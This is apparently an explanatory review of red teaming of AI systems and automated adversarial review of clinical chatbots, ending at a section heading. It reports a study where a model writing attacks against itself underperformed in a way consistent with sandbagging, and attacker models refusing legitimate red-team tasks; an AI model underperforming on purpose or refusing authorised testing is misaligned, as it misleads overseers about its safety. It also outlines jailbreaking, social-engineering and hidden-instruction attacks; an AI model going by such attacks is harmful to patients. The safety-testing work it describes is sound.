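# Red teaming of AI systems and automated adversarial review in medicine and other high-stakes work

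## What red teaming is, and what changes when it runs during use

Red teaming is an organised, authorised attempt to make a system fail, so that its owners can correct it. The attackers, whether people or programs, form the red team. Armies have used red teams to test war plans, and companies have used them to test their computer networks. AI developers now use them to test their models, and the AI system under attack is called the target. Unlike an ordinary intruder, a red team has the owner's permission and must report afterwards how the attack worked.

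Most red teaming takes place before a system goes into service, or at intervals afterward. Since 2025 researchers have also tried reviewing AI output during use. One AI model drafts a recommendation, such as a change to a patient's medicines, and a second model searches the draft for faults before a doctor or patient acts on it. Researchers describe this review in the language of red teaming, but the two do different jobs, so the usefulness of red teaming doesn't show that this review is useful too.

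Both depend on language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses one to hold a conversation. A model's output can be fluent but false, and a wrong dose can sound as confident as a right one. An agent is a language model that can use tools and has some freedom to act in steps. For example, it might look up a patient's blood results and then, depending on what they show, open the list of current drugs. An adversarial agent is an AI program that searches for inputs or situations in which a target fails. Inference time is when a model answers a real request, after developers have trained and tested it.

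### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s, when the red side modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran many of these simulations for the US government.

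Intelligence agencies have used red teams to challenge their own analysts' conclusions rather than to play the enemy. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to argue against the prevailing view. The US Central Intelligence Agency created its own Red Cell after the attacks of September 2001. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA handbook for analysts, calls the underlying problem the "mind-set" challenge and attributes it to incomplete and ambiguous evidence, adversaries who hide their intentions, and the limits of the human mind.

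The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, brought these traditions under one definition in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It defined red teaming by its "deliberate challenge" to an organisation's own plans and assumptions. Red teams could be surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates or outside advisers who offer independent judgement. The Board's example of a devil's advocate was a 1998 committee on ballistic missiles under Donald Rumsfeld, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat. An AI model that reviews a clinical recommendation is much more like that committee than like a surrogate adversary, because it works from the patient's record and checks whether the record supports a different answer.

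The Board called the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best". In one missile-defence programme, small groups of young officers and engineers designed countermeasures to the American system without access to classified information about it. Some of their devices flew in real tests, but the Board could not tell whether the work had much effect on the missile programme. The organisers of Millennium Challenge, a large 2002 exercise, promised the opposing side some free play but then scripted events so tightly that it had none.

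Red teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) began sending independent evaluators to attack classified systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Expert groups known as tiger teams did similar work for other organisations.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The best-known exercise of that period took place in June 1997. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to push the United States into changing its policy towards those countries, and a blue team from several agencies had to recommend responses. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified papers. The red team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet.

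Accounts of the exercise often mix up what was simulated and what was real. According to Security Magazine, which interviewed two former NSA officials, the attack on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities was a tabletop game, but the intrusion into the computers of US Pacific Command actually happened. Within four days the red team had root access, meaning full administrative control, to more than 35 government networks. Richard Marshall, then the NSA's senior lawyer, recalled that to get permission he had to convince the Attorney General, among others, that the exercise would break no law and would not bring down the internet.

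Many of the systems required no log-in or accepted very simple passwords, SC Magazine reported, citing Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*. This is a typical red-team finding because it describes a kind of failure found across many machines. The exercise also exposed a gap that no scan of individual computers would have found. Major General John Campbell said in Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) that nobody had been in charge of defending the department's networks. In December 1998 the department set up a joint task force for network defence, with Campbell in command.

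Martelle credits the exercise with leading directly to that task force, which later grew into U.S. Cyber Command, but other events probably contributed. Early in 1998, two teenagers broke into Defense Department systems in a real attack, which Campbell said reinforced the lesson. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* lists the exercise as one of several causes of growing concern. Marshall concluded that the department acted on some lessons and postponed others for policy and budget reasons.

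The exercise still serves as a template. *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of proposals against hidden sabotage of AI models, asks the US government to fund periodic exercises of the same kind at the leading AI companies. It says it is unclear how a red team would test for one important threat, the poisoning of the text a model first learns from.

### Two meanings among AI developers

Red teaming spread quickly through the wider AI field after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The term is troublesome because it covers very different problems, and the order's definition goes on to list discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and deliberate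 misuse together.

Testing for misuse and testing for ordinary errors call for different testers. In misuse testing, the tester plays someone who wants harmful help from the model, such as instructions for a weapon, and tries to get past its refusals. In a search for ordinary errors, the tester can play an honest user, and the failure is a wrong answer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes how the term has widened from testing a model's security towards provoking "undesired or incorrect responses". Feffer and colleagues examined six public exercises, on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic among others, and found goals that ranged from specific national security risks to anything a tester might consider "harmful". A hospital therefore learns rather little from hearing that a developer has red-teamed its model, because the team may have spent all its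 time on weapons and never asked about a drug dose.

Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers mostly attack a finished model and leave out the organisation and people around it, whereas military red teams could question whether a plan should go ahead at all. This criticism seems right for medicine, where a correct answer can still hurt a patient if the chatbot has the wrong person's record open.

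### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of questions and scores the answers the same way, so the scores can be compared. A red team changes its questions according to what the target does, so it can find failures that nobody thought to include in a fixed set. But because red teams choose cases that are hard, their results are weak evidence of how often the target fails in normal use.

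In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a defined computer system. For a hospital chatbot, they might test whether an outsider can reach the patient files behind it. The chatbot could pass that test and still recommend twice the safe dose of a drug. Eligible Receiver included real intrusion of this sort in a larger exercise about how the government would respond.

An audit checks whether an organization meets a written standard, for instance whether the hospital keeps the logs that its rules require. An auditor's findings can count against the people being audited, and Feffer and colleagues cite earlier writers who warn that people who mistake a red team for an audit may share less about their weaknesses. In practice, however, the two overlap. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, describes the boundaries between red teaming and both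 auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred.

### Attacking a system, reviewing an answer

Suppose that a hospital runs a chatbot to answer questions from discharged patients about their medicines.

The red team starts testing the chatbot before the launch. Its members write as patients might, with misspelt drug names and two questions in one message, and sometimes falsely claim to be nurses. After a few hundred messages, they notice that if a patient mentions kidney disease early in a conversation and asks about a painkiller much later, the chatbot tends to answer as though the patient's kidneys were healthy. The team tries other painkillers and other illnesses to learn how far the fault extends, then writes a report that includes the messages that trigger it. The developers change the system before any real patient has received one of the bad answers.

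The adversarial reviewer is a model instructed to find faults in one particular recommendation, and it starts work after the chatbot has launched. For example, a woman with chronic kidney disease who takes the blood-pressure drug lisinopril asks a hospital's chatbot whether she can have ibuprofen for her back. The chatbot, which is the drafter here, writes that she can, with food. Before the answer reaches her, the reviewer receives her question, her record and the draft. It objects that ibuprofen can harm kidneys that are already weak, that the risk is greater alongside lisinopril, and that the draft mentions neither. The hospital's rules then determine whether the chatbot rewrites the answer or a nurse steps in. The reviewer may have prevented an injury, but it has not changed the chatbot, which can make the same mistake with the next patient.

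A red team attacks a system through its inputs to find classes of failure, which it describes in a report. An adversarial reviewer looks for errors in a single output and raises any objections to it. A hospital can use both, but once it has installed a reviewer, the next red team should attack the reviewer as part of the system.

There is a good argument for using the reviewer as well, because no amount of testing before launch can anticipate every problem, as Majumdar and colleagues point out. Patients will bring combinations of illness and medicine that no tester imagined. But the reviewer's job is harder in one respect. Red-teamers write their own cases, so they know from the start that the imaginary patient has bad kidneys and roughly what a safe answer would be. The reviewer has to handle whatever arrives, perhaps within seconds, without being told whether the draft contains an error,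 and most drafts will not contain one.

Suppose one hostile message in a thousand draws a dangerous answer from the chatbot. If each message is an independent try, a red team that sends 3,000 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Messages that draw no dangerous answer take up only the team's time. One serious finding makes the exercise worthwhile but does not complete it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, describes the usual aim as coverage of the system's whole "harm surface", and a team that finds one fault, or none, may have left most of that surface untested.

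Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 of the chatbot's drafts, of which 20 are wrong. The prevalence of errors, the share of drafts that are faulty before review, is 2 per cent. The reviewer's sensitivity, the share of faulty drafts it flags, is 80 per cent, and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct drafts it flags, is 10 per cent. It catches 16 of the errors and lets 4 through to patients. It also objects to 98 of the 980 correct drafts, so only about one in seven of its 114 objections is justified.

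The 98 false alarms are an ongoing burden on patients that a red team never creates. Each one makes somebody wait while a nurse reads the objection or, if no nurse is involved, may lead the chatbot to withdraw correct advice. A less suspicious reviewer would raise fewer false alarms but probably miss more than four of the errors.

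## How people red-team an AI system

Human red-team exercises tend to follow the same steps. The organisers choose the harms to look for and the kind of user to imitate, recruit testers, give them access to the system and write their instructions. The testers then probe the system, a judge decides which of its outputs count as failures, and the organisers report the results. Choices at every step affect what the team finds, so two competent teams can test the same system and find different weaknesses.

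Two clinical exercises illustrate the steps well, because their organisers published the details. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to test the versions of ChatGPT available in late 2023. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop where 46 people spent about two hours testing four models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the failure rates are out of date, though the methods are less so.

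### Choosing the harms and the adversary

A team checking whether a hospital chatbot leaks patient records will write quite different messages from a team checking whether it recommends wrong painkiller doses. Chang and colleagues settled on four categories before their event: safety (advice that would hurt a patient who followed it), privacy, factual accuracy and bias. Balazadeh and colleagues defined harm broadly. They asked the clinicians in each group to describe their working day, think of places where a language model might help, and report any answer that could do damage there. The organisers sorted the failures into categories afterwards.

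A fixed list makes results easier to count, but testers may overlook a failure that fits none of its categories. Open-ended testing avoids that problem but depends heavily on who takes part.

Both groups assumed that the user meant well. Chang and colleagues told participants to leave out commands that nobody would type in real care, such as "you are a racist doctor". In *The PIEE Cycle*, Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues (2025) assume a more hostile user. Their proposed procedure, which clinical teams could follow without much knowledge of AI, is named after its four phases: planning and preparation, information gathering and prompt generation, execution, and evaluation. The team begins by writing down its goals and the target's known defences and weaknesses. A paediatric emergency department, for example, might decide to test how reliably a model triages infants with fever.

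The team then builds patient cases around several kinds of attack. Jailbreaking means rewording a request until the model stops refusing it. In social engineering, the tester claims authority, perhaps as a senior physician, and asks the model to endorse a harmful decision. Distractor attacks hide the harmful request among harmless ones, and formatting attacks disguise it with odd spacing or capitals. After running the cases, the team scores the answers, proposes fixes and plans to test again as threats change.

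Most of these attacks suit a public chatbot better than a tool that only doctors use. Social engineering matters for both, because a real senior doctor can be wrong and a model that defers to rank will repeat the mistake. PIEE's scoring is less convincing. Its main performance measures include the target's response time in seconds and how often the target recognises the harmful part of a case. A model could do well on both and still recommend the wrong dose, so a team would have to rely on PIEE's separate scores for factual errors, bias and ethics. Trabilsy and colleagues call the procedure conceptual and say that validation is still under way. They don't yet have evidence that a team using it finds more problems than a few clinicians would find in an afternoon without it.

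### Recruiting testers and giving them access

Testers can only report failures that they recognise. A liver specialist may not notice that an answer about a skin condition is wrong. Both clinical exercises therefore mixed backgrounds within each group. Chang and colleagues put at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer at every table, and noticed that the clinicians brought ethically difficult cases while the technical participants knew how to push the models to their limits. At the 2024 workshop, only 18 of the 46 participants described themselves as clinical, and many specialties were not represented. All the participants had volunteered at a conference on machine learning in healthcare, so they probably knew more about AI than the average doctor.

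*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 run by people and the rest by programs. Human testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks, and payments ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts. Some organisers set rules that steered testers away from whole classes of failure. One exercise capped each message at 30 words, which leaves little room for a medical history. Another gave no points for an attack that took more than a set number of turns, which gives testers little reason to hold the kind of long conversation in which a chatbot might forget about a patient's kidney disease.

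Testers' access to a system also affects which failures they find. At the 2024 workshop, participants could upload images to GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 but not to Llama 3 70B or Mistral 7B. They reported six failures of image interpretation, all on GPT-4o, but this isn't evidence that GPT-4o was worse than the two models that couldn't receive images. Testers in both exercises also used general-purpose models rather than a hospital's finished product. When a hospital connects a model to its records and adds its own instructions, the resulting system can fail in different ways.

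Developers largely decide which models outsiders can test. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models out of their study. Some openly available models have licences that forbid such tests. Independent evidence therefore tends to accumulate on models whose developers allow testing, which may not be the ones hospitals buy.

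### Writing the instructions

People respond differently to the same problem when it is worded differently, which psychologists call the "framing effect." Feffer and colleagues suspected that instructions to red-teamers have this effect. The instructions they collected range from a single line to several hundred words. Some only tell the tester to make the AI behave badly, and others list categories of harm with criteria for each.

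To measure the effect, the researchers took five sets of instructions from real human exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each set for three areas of harm (to autonomy, physical safety and mental health) at three levels of precision. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest specified instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each of the resulting 45 versions and tried them on five target models. Of these 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results.

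A further model acted as judge. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counted as making the target fail. These are the rates across all five targets:

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Precision of the harm named | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harmful behaviour | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
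| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant, and the pattern held when the researchers repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target. To explain the last two rows, they suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may make the target refuse.

I would not tell a hospital to delete its definitions of harm on this evidence.

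Only two of the five original sets contained examples and only two contained definitions, so each comparison is between a few documents that differ in many other ways. The comparison of precision is also flawed because narrowing the harm sometimes changed the subject. For example, the narrower autonomy instructions were about copyright rather than a person's loss of control over their own decisions. All the testers were programs, and nobody has yet run the same comparison with people.

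The size of the effect is also easy to overstate. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Either change would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to roughly 20 or 21 per cent. The measured features of the instructions explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Still, the choice of what to ask about mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. If a team reports few failures in some area, a reader needs to see the instructions before taking that as good news about the model.

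### Probing the target

Testers mostly probe a system by sending a message, reading the answer, changing one thing and trying again. Balazadeh and colleagues asked participants who found a failure to make small changes to the wording and see whether the failure went away. In one test, a participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. In another, the tester told GPT-4o that it was an orthopaedic surgeon and described a woman with knee pain. GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement, although her symptoms pointed to sciatica or an inflamed bursa. The organisers called this anchoring, meaning that the model gave too much weight to a misleading detail in the question, probably the surgeon's role.

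Participants in the exercise by Chang and colleagues found that indirect requests often got past safeguards that direct questions triggered. When they asked whether it was acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place, the models' answer was no. But when a tester asked for a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, GPT-4.0 wrote it. It also complied when the tester asked instead for a voice message for the man's receptionist. In other tests, participants changed only the patient's race. Some of the models' plans for patients who had fallen included pain management if the patient was White but not if the patient was Black.

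People's habits affect which models they test. Participants at the 2024 workshop preferred ChatGPT, and 18 of their 32 failure-producing prompts involved GPT-4o, so the other models were tested less thoroughly. People can also try far fewer wordings in two hours than an automated attacker, which can try thousands.

### Labelling the answers

Chang and colleagues had each group grade the answers it received. Six medical students, all co-authors of the paper, then reviewed every response again. Two students judged each one, and a third broke ties. The review was slow because many errors were hard to spot. One answer cited three real scientific references with the correct journals, but none supported its advice, so a judge who checked only that the references existed would have missed the error.

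The organisers ran each prompt in the full set of 376 once on GPT-3.5, GPT-4.0, GPT-4.0 with internet access and, in September 2024, the newer GPT-4o. They judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1 per cent) inappropriate. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate at 25.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 20.4, GPT-4.0 with internet access at 17.8 and GPT-4.0 without it at 16.5.

Accuracy problems were the most common, with 156 responses, then bias with 101, safety with 71 and privacy with 31. Some responses fell into more than one category. The failures ranged from trivial to alarming. When a tester gave the date of a pregnant 16-year-old's last period as 1 September, GPT-3.5 put her due date at 30 November, about six months too early. In a role-play, it agreed to suspend a dying man's do-not-resuscitate order for the night after his relative threatened to sue. But the accuracy category also included vague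 or misleadingly framed answers. The safety figure is arguably more useful to a hospital, and those 71 failures make up less than 5 per cent of all responses.

The testers wrote difficult prompts on purpose, so neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use. They also worked in English at a single academic centre, and no clinical ethicist reviewed the answers.

### Testing the next version

Chang and colleagues also found 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered acceptably but at least one of the later versions had not. That is 21.5 per cent of all 376 prompts. The abstract gives this figure as a share of the responses that GPT-3.5 got right, but there were 279 of those, so the correct share is 29 per cent.

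Every version after GPT-3.5 failed less often overall, but a hospital that had tested GPT-3.5 and then upgraded could still have received unsafe answers to questions that GPT-3.5 had answered safely. This is the best argument for rerunning the old tests whenever the model changes.

The count of 81 prompts probably overstates the deterioration. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and the later versions had three chances to fail each prompt, while GPT-3.5 had only one. Counting improvement the same way, at least one later version gave an acceptable answer to 85 of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 failed.

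Failures found by red-teaming don't always recur. Balazadeh and colleagues tried the prompts from their workshop again two to four months later. Their counts add up to 27 recurrences of the original failure in 37 attempts on the same model. Failures found on other models reappeared in 4 of 14 attempts on GPT-4o and 16 of 22 on Gemini Flash 1.5. The organisers can't say how much of the change was due to model updates and how much to chance. A careful retest would therefore run each prompt several times on both the old and new versions of a model.

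### Reporting, and the charge of "security theater"

Reports often leave out information readers need to interpret them. The 2024 workshop recorded failures but not acceptable answers, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from its 32 prompts. Feffer and colleagues found that some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions, though others omit them deliberately to prevent misuse.

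In a 2024 survey, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues warned that red teaming, when offered as a cure for every risk, comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They argued that nobody had agreed on what an exercise must cover, who should take part or what the organisers must disclose, so a developer could reassure buyers after almost any amount of work.

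The best reply to this objection is that a failure is worth knowing about even if the exercise was loosely planned. GPT-3.5's six-month error in a due date needed fixing whether or not anyone had agreed on a scope beforehand. The objection is much stronger when a test finds no failures, or when two models are compared after being tested by different teams. Organisers can partly address it even in those cases by publishing details of the exercise. The 2024 survey included a list of questions about scope, team and criteria for success, and Balazadeh and colleagues published their answers, including one about their own blind spots. Chang and colleagues published their prompts and graded responses, so others can challenge the grades.

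That reply is only a partial answer. When asked what level of risk would be acceptable, Balazadeh and colleagues wrote that it depended on the clinical workflow, which doesn't give a hospital a threshold. Their completed list also names a different version of Llama from the one in their methods section and omits Mistral.

European law now requires some of this work. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Their technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can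 request, must describe any internal or external adversarial testing. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

The EU AI Act does not specify the number of testers, their expertise or the wording of their instructions. The testing duty in Article 55 falls on the model's provider and concerns large-scale risks, so a developer could plausibly meet it without anyone asking the model whether a patient with kidney disease can take ibuprofen. A hospital that wants to know how its chatbot answers that question will have to test the chatbot itself.

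## How adversarial agents search for failures, and how they differ from human teams

An adversarial agent tries and revises attacks as a human tester does, but it works by itself and can repeat the cycle hundreds of times. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) made the early case for automating this work by having one language model write tests that made another fail. The attacking model was sometimes given a plain request, sometimes given examples, and sometimes trained with rewards for successful attacks. Most later systems share a single loop.

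### The search loop

Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) write the loop out in symbols in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. It begins with a task, q, and a first attempt, x₀. The task might be to make a hospital chatbot recommend a painkiller that is unsafe for the patient. Then, in each round k:

1. The target runs on the attempt xₖ and leaves a record, τₖ, of its answers, the tools it used and anything it changed.
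2. A judge, J, reads the record and returns yₖ = J(q, τₖ), which is 1 if the attempt made the target fail and 0 if it didn't.
3. If the result is 0, a critic, C, explains what stopped the attempt from working: cₖ = C(τₖ).
4. A proposer, P, uses that explanation to write the next attempt: xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ, cₖ).

The loop ends when the judge returns 1 or the agent reaches the round limit. The agent resets the target before each attempt so that the previous one doesn't affect the result.

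Suppose the first attempt is a message from an imaginary patient with kidney disease who asks about ibuprofen. The chatbot opens the patient's list of diagnoses, finds the kidney disease and advises against the drug, so the judge returns 0. The critic points out that the chatbot relied on the diagnosis list. The proposer then invents a patient whose kidney disease appears only in a specialist's letter. If the chatbot skips the letter and recommends ibuprofen, the judge returns 1, and the agent has found a fault that could hurt real patients.

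The critic is useful because the same answer can have different causes. The chatbot may be ignoring the diagnoses and advising everyone against painkillers. Moving the diagnosis to a letter would then achieve nothing, and the proposer would need a different idea.

Revision can turn a useless attacker into a useful one. In the experiment on red-team instructions by Feffer and colleagues, the attacks didn't work as first written, so the researchers ran them through a loop of this kind. Their judge scored each answer out of ten and counted six or more as a success. Even a score of 1 or 0 can therefore depend on a cutoff that the score doesn't show.

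### Rewarding variety

An agent that is rewarded only for success has no reason to look for a second fault. Suppose one kind of message makes a chatbot fail nine times in ten, and another kind, which exposes a separate fault, works six times in ten. The agent gets the most reward by sending only the first kind, with small changes in wording. After 500 successes, the developers would know about only one of the two faults.

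A diversity reward changes that calculation. In a simple version, the agent's reward for an attempt x is

R(x) = J(x) − λS(x)

where J(x) is the judge's verdict, S(x) measures from 0 to 1 how closely x resembles the successful attempts already found, and λ sets the price of resemblance. With λ at 0.5, one more copy of the reliable message earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. A message that exposes the other fault, with a resemblance of only 0.1, earns 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the agent switches to it.

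Designers can also write search rules that produce a variety of attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which the agent must cover several categories of threat within a fixed number of queries. The paper reports that the system kept finding new faults after simpler methods had stopped. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Samvelyan and colleagues, describes a search that keeps the best attack of each kind instead of the best overall.

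All of this depends on how the program measures the similarity between questions, which is difficult in medicine. Questions about ibuprofen and naproxen use different words but may expose the same fault, because both drugs can harm weak kidneys. Two questions may also expose different faults even though they are almost identical, with one asking about 5 mg of a drug and the other about 50 mg. A hospital would learn more from a count of distinct faults, sorted by a pharmacist, than from an attack success rate.

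### The target as critic and as proposer

A designer also has to decide whether the critic and the proposer each run in the session where the target has just resisted an attempt, or in a separate session that receives only selected parts of that session. Kang and colleagues compared three arrangements, using the same model for every role within each comparison so that differences in ability wouldn't affect the result.

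Their targets were agents working in simulated telecoms, office, customer-service and programming systems. Some attempts were harmful requests from the user, and others hid harmful instructions in material the agent would come across during an innocent task. The judge inspected the simulated system afterwards to see whether the harmful change had happened. The table gives the attack success rates, and its last column shows a smaller follow-up on the newer model GPT-5.5.

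| Critic | Proposer | Main test | GPT-5.5, range over four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 37.8–57.4% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 42.8–64.7% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 36.2–62.3% |

The target's session was the better critic, probably because it still contained the instructions, tool results and reasoning that had shaped the target's behaviour. When the researchers deleted only the reasoning, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points.

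The same session was poor at proposing attacks. The model refused 47.8 per cent of tasks, up from 13.9 per cent, because it now had to write a better attack against itself. Refusals don't explain the whole drop in success, however. In one set-up, built on GPT-5.1, the model refused only 3.6 per cent of the time, yet success on direct requests still fell from 85.5 to 60.6 per cent. Its proposals were weaker than its criticism suggested it could produce. Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with "sandbagging", meaning performance below a model's real ability, but they don't claim to know the cause.

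The finding about critics looks stronger than the one about proposers. On GPT-5.5, moving the proposer into the target's session lowered the score by 2.4 to 10.6 points, compared with 17 in the main test. For direct requests, giving both jobs to the target worked better than giving both to separate sessions. The paper's detailed tables also give the same figures for direct attacks on the telecoms and office systems, which looks like a copying error. Those figures matter because the paper reports the critic's largest advantage on the office system.

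An attacking model that refuses to write some attacks can make its target look safer than it is. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacking model's reasoning mode because the model refused to write attacks with it on. A hospital searching for ordinary medical errors would probably get fewer refusals, because a question about a painkiller contains nothing objectionable.

### DAS, a search built for medicine

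Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) adapted the loop to medicine in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. They applied their system, DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), to 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the versions date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest models. DAS covers four areas, and "failure" means something different in each.

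| Area | Starting material | What counts as a failure | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Exam questions that the model had answered correctly | A wrong answer within five rounds of alterations | 94% |
| Privacy | 81 requests that would breach privacy law if fulfilled | A response that shares protected information | 86% |
| Bias | 415 clinical cases | A changed answer after an added cue or a new description of the patient | 81% for the most effective cue |
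| Hallucination | 131 prompts that had defeated older models | A false, unsafe or badly reasoned statement | 74% |

The robustness test makes the fullest use of the loop. Pan and colleagues began with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, on which the models' median score was 86 per cent. They then told the models that more than one option could be correct, and the median fell to 80 per cent. For each model they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and passed them to an agent, which could alter a question in six ways:

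- replace the correct option with "none of the options are correct"
- add plausible wrong options, so that the model has eight or nine to choose from
- reverse the question, so that it asks which drug is not the best choice
- insert an irrelevant detail, such as the illness of a relative or a pet
- add three sentences that favour a wrong answer, for instance by mentioning that colleagues prefer it
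- change a number to an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48 °C, and add an option saying that the text contains an error

The agent reads the model's earlier answers before choosing its next alteration or combination of alterations. It always starts from the original question, so changes don't accumulate across rounds. It stops after five rounds or at the first wrong answer.

Physicians checked both the altered questions and the automated judges. Two board-certified physicians examined 100 questions for each of three kinds of alteration. They judged 97 per cent of the impossible-number questions valid, along with 96 per cent of the reversed questions and 86 per cent of those with extra options. Pan and colleagues treated the negated and distracting versions as valid by design. On privacy, the judge model matched physicians' judgements on 186 of 200 responses, and a rule-based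 program matched them on 162. The detector of false medical statements was right 81.9 per cent of the time.

In the robustness test, the median model changed 94 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. (A caption calls this figure a mean, but the averages for proprietary and open models, 86.7 and 98 per cent, imply a mean of about 92 per cent at most.) Even the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69 per cent of its questions.

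### What the 94 per cent measures

A patient who asks one of these models a question does not face a 94 per cent chance of a wrong answer.

The number is based on the worst result of up to five tries. If every try had an independent 43 per cent chance of producing a wrong answer, about 94 per cent of questions would fail at least once (1 − 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.94). The tries aren't independent, because the agent learns from each one, but the calculation illustrates how quickly repeated attempts raise the total. The most effective single alteration, reversing the question, caused failures 60 per cent of the time on average.

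The alterations also make the exam harder in ways that have little to do with patients. On a reversed question, a model must name every option except the best one, and Pan and colleagues mark a partly complete list as wrong. A doctor might also miss an option. Without scores from doctors who took the altered exam, nobody can say how much of the 94 per cent reflects poor medical reasoning and how much reflects confusing questions.

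The physicians found that 14 per cent of the questions with extra options were invalid, and a model may fail an invalid question even if its answer is sensible. Because the agent keeps going until it records a failure, invalid questions probably make up a larger share of the recorded failures than of all the altered questions.

Pan and colleagues' second robustness test avoids some of these objections. They used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The agent chose one criterion that the model's first answer had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the question once to try to make the model miss it. The six best models failed 76 per cent of the time on average. This result doesn't depend on five tries or on exam tricks, so it is better evidence that the models' advice is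 fragile. It doesn't show how often the models would fail in ordinary care, because the agent aimed each rewrite at one particular weakness.

The privacy result is more worrying than it first appears, because the models gave away the information in response to plain requests, before any attack began. The abstract nonetheless presents the 86 per cent as leaks that DAS "elicited". A warning to follow US and European privacy law brought the rate down only to 67 per cent. The researchers chose the 81 scenarios to be risky, but a busy clinician could innocently type many of these requests, unlike a reversed exam question.

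The bias figure measures how easily a recommendation changes, whether or not the change makes it worse. Adding one sentence, such as a senior colleague's opinion, changed the answer in 81 per cent of cases. Changing the patient's described identity did so in 24 per cent, as did changing the emotional tone. The researchers deliberately left out clinical detail, so many of the cases had no single right answer.

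The hallucination test reuses prompts from a human exercise, apparently the ChatGPT exercise run by Chang, Farah and colleagues, instead of searching for new failures. The researchers kept only prompts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were known to have failed. A high failure rate on these prompts shows that newer models still have some of the older models' weaknesses.

### Would a real patient or doctor ask this?

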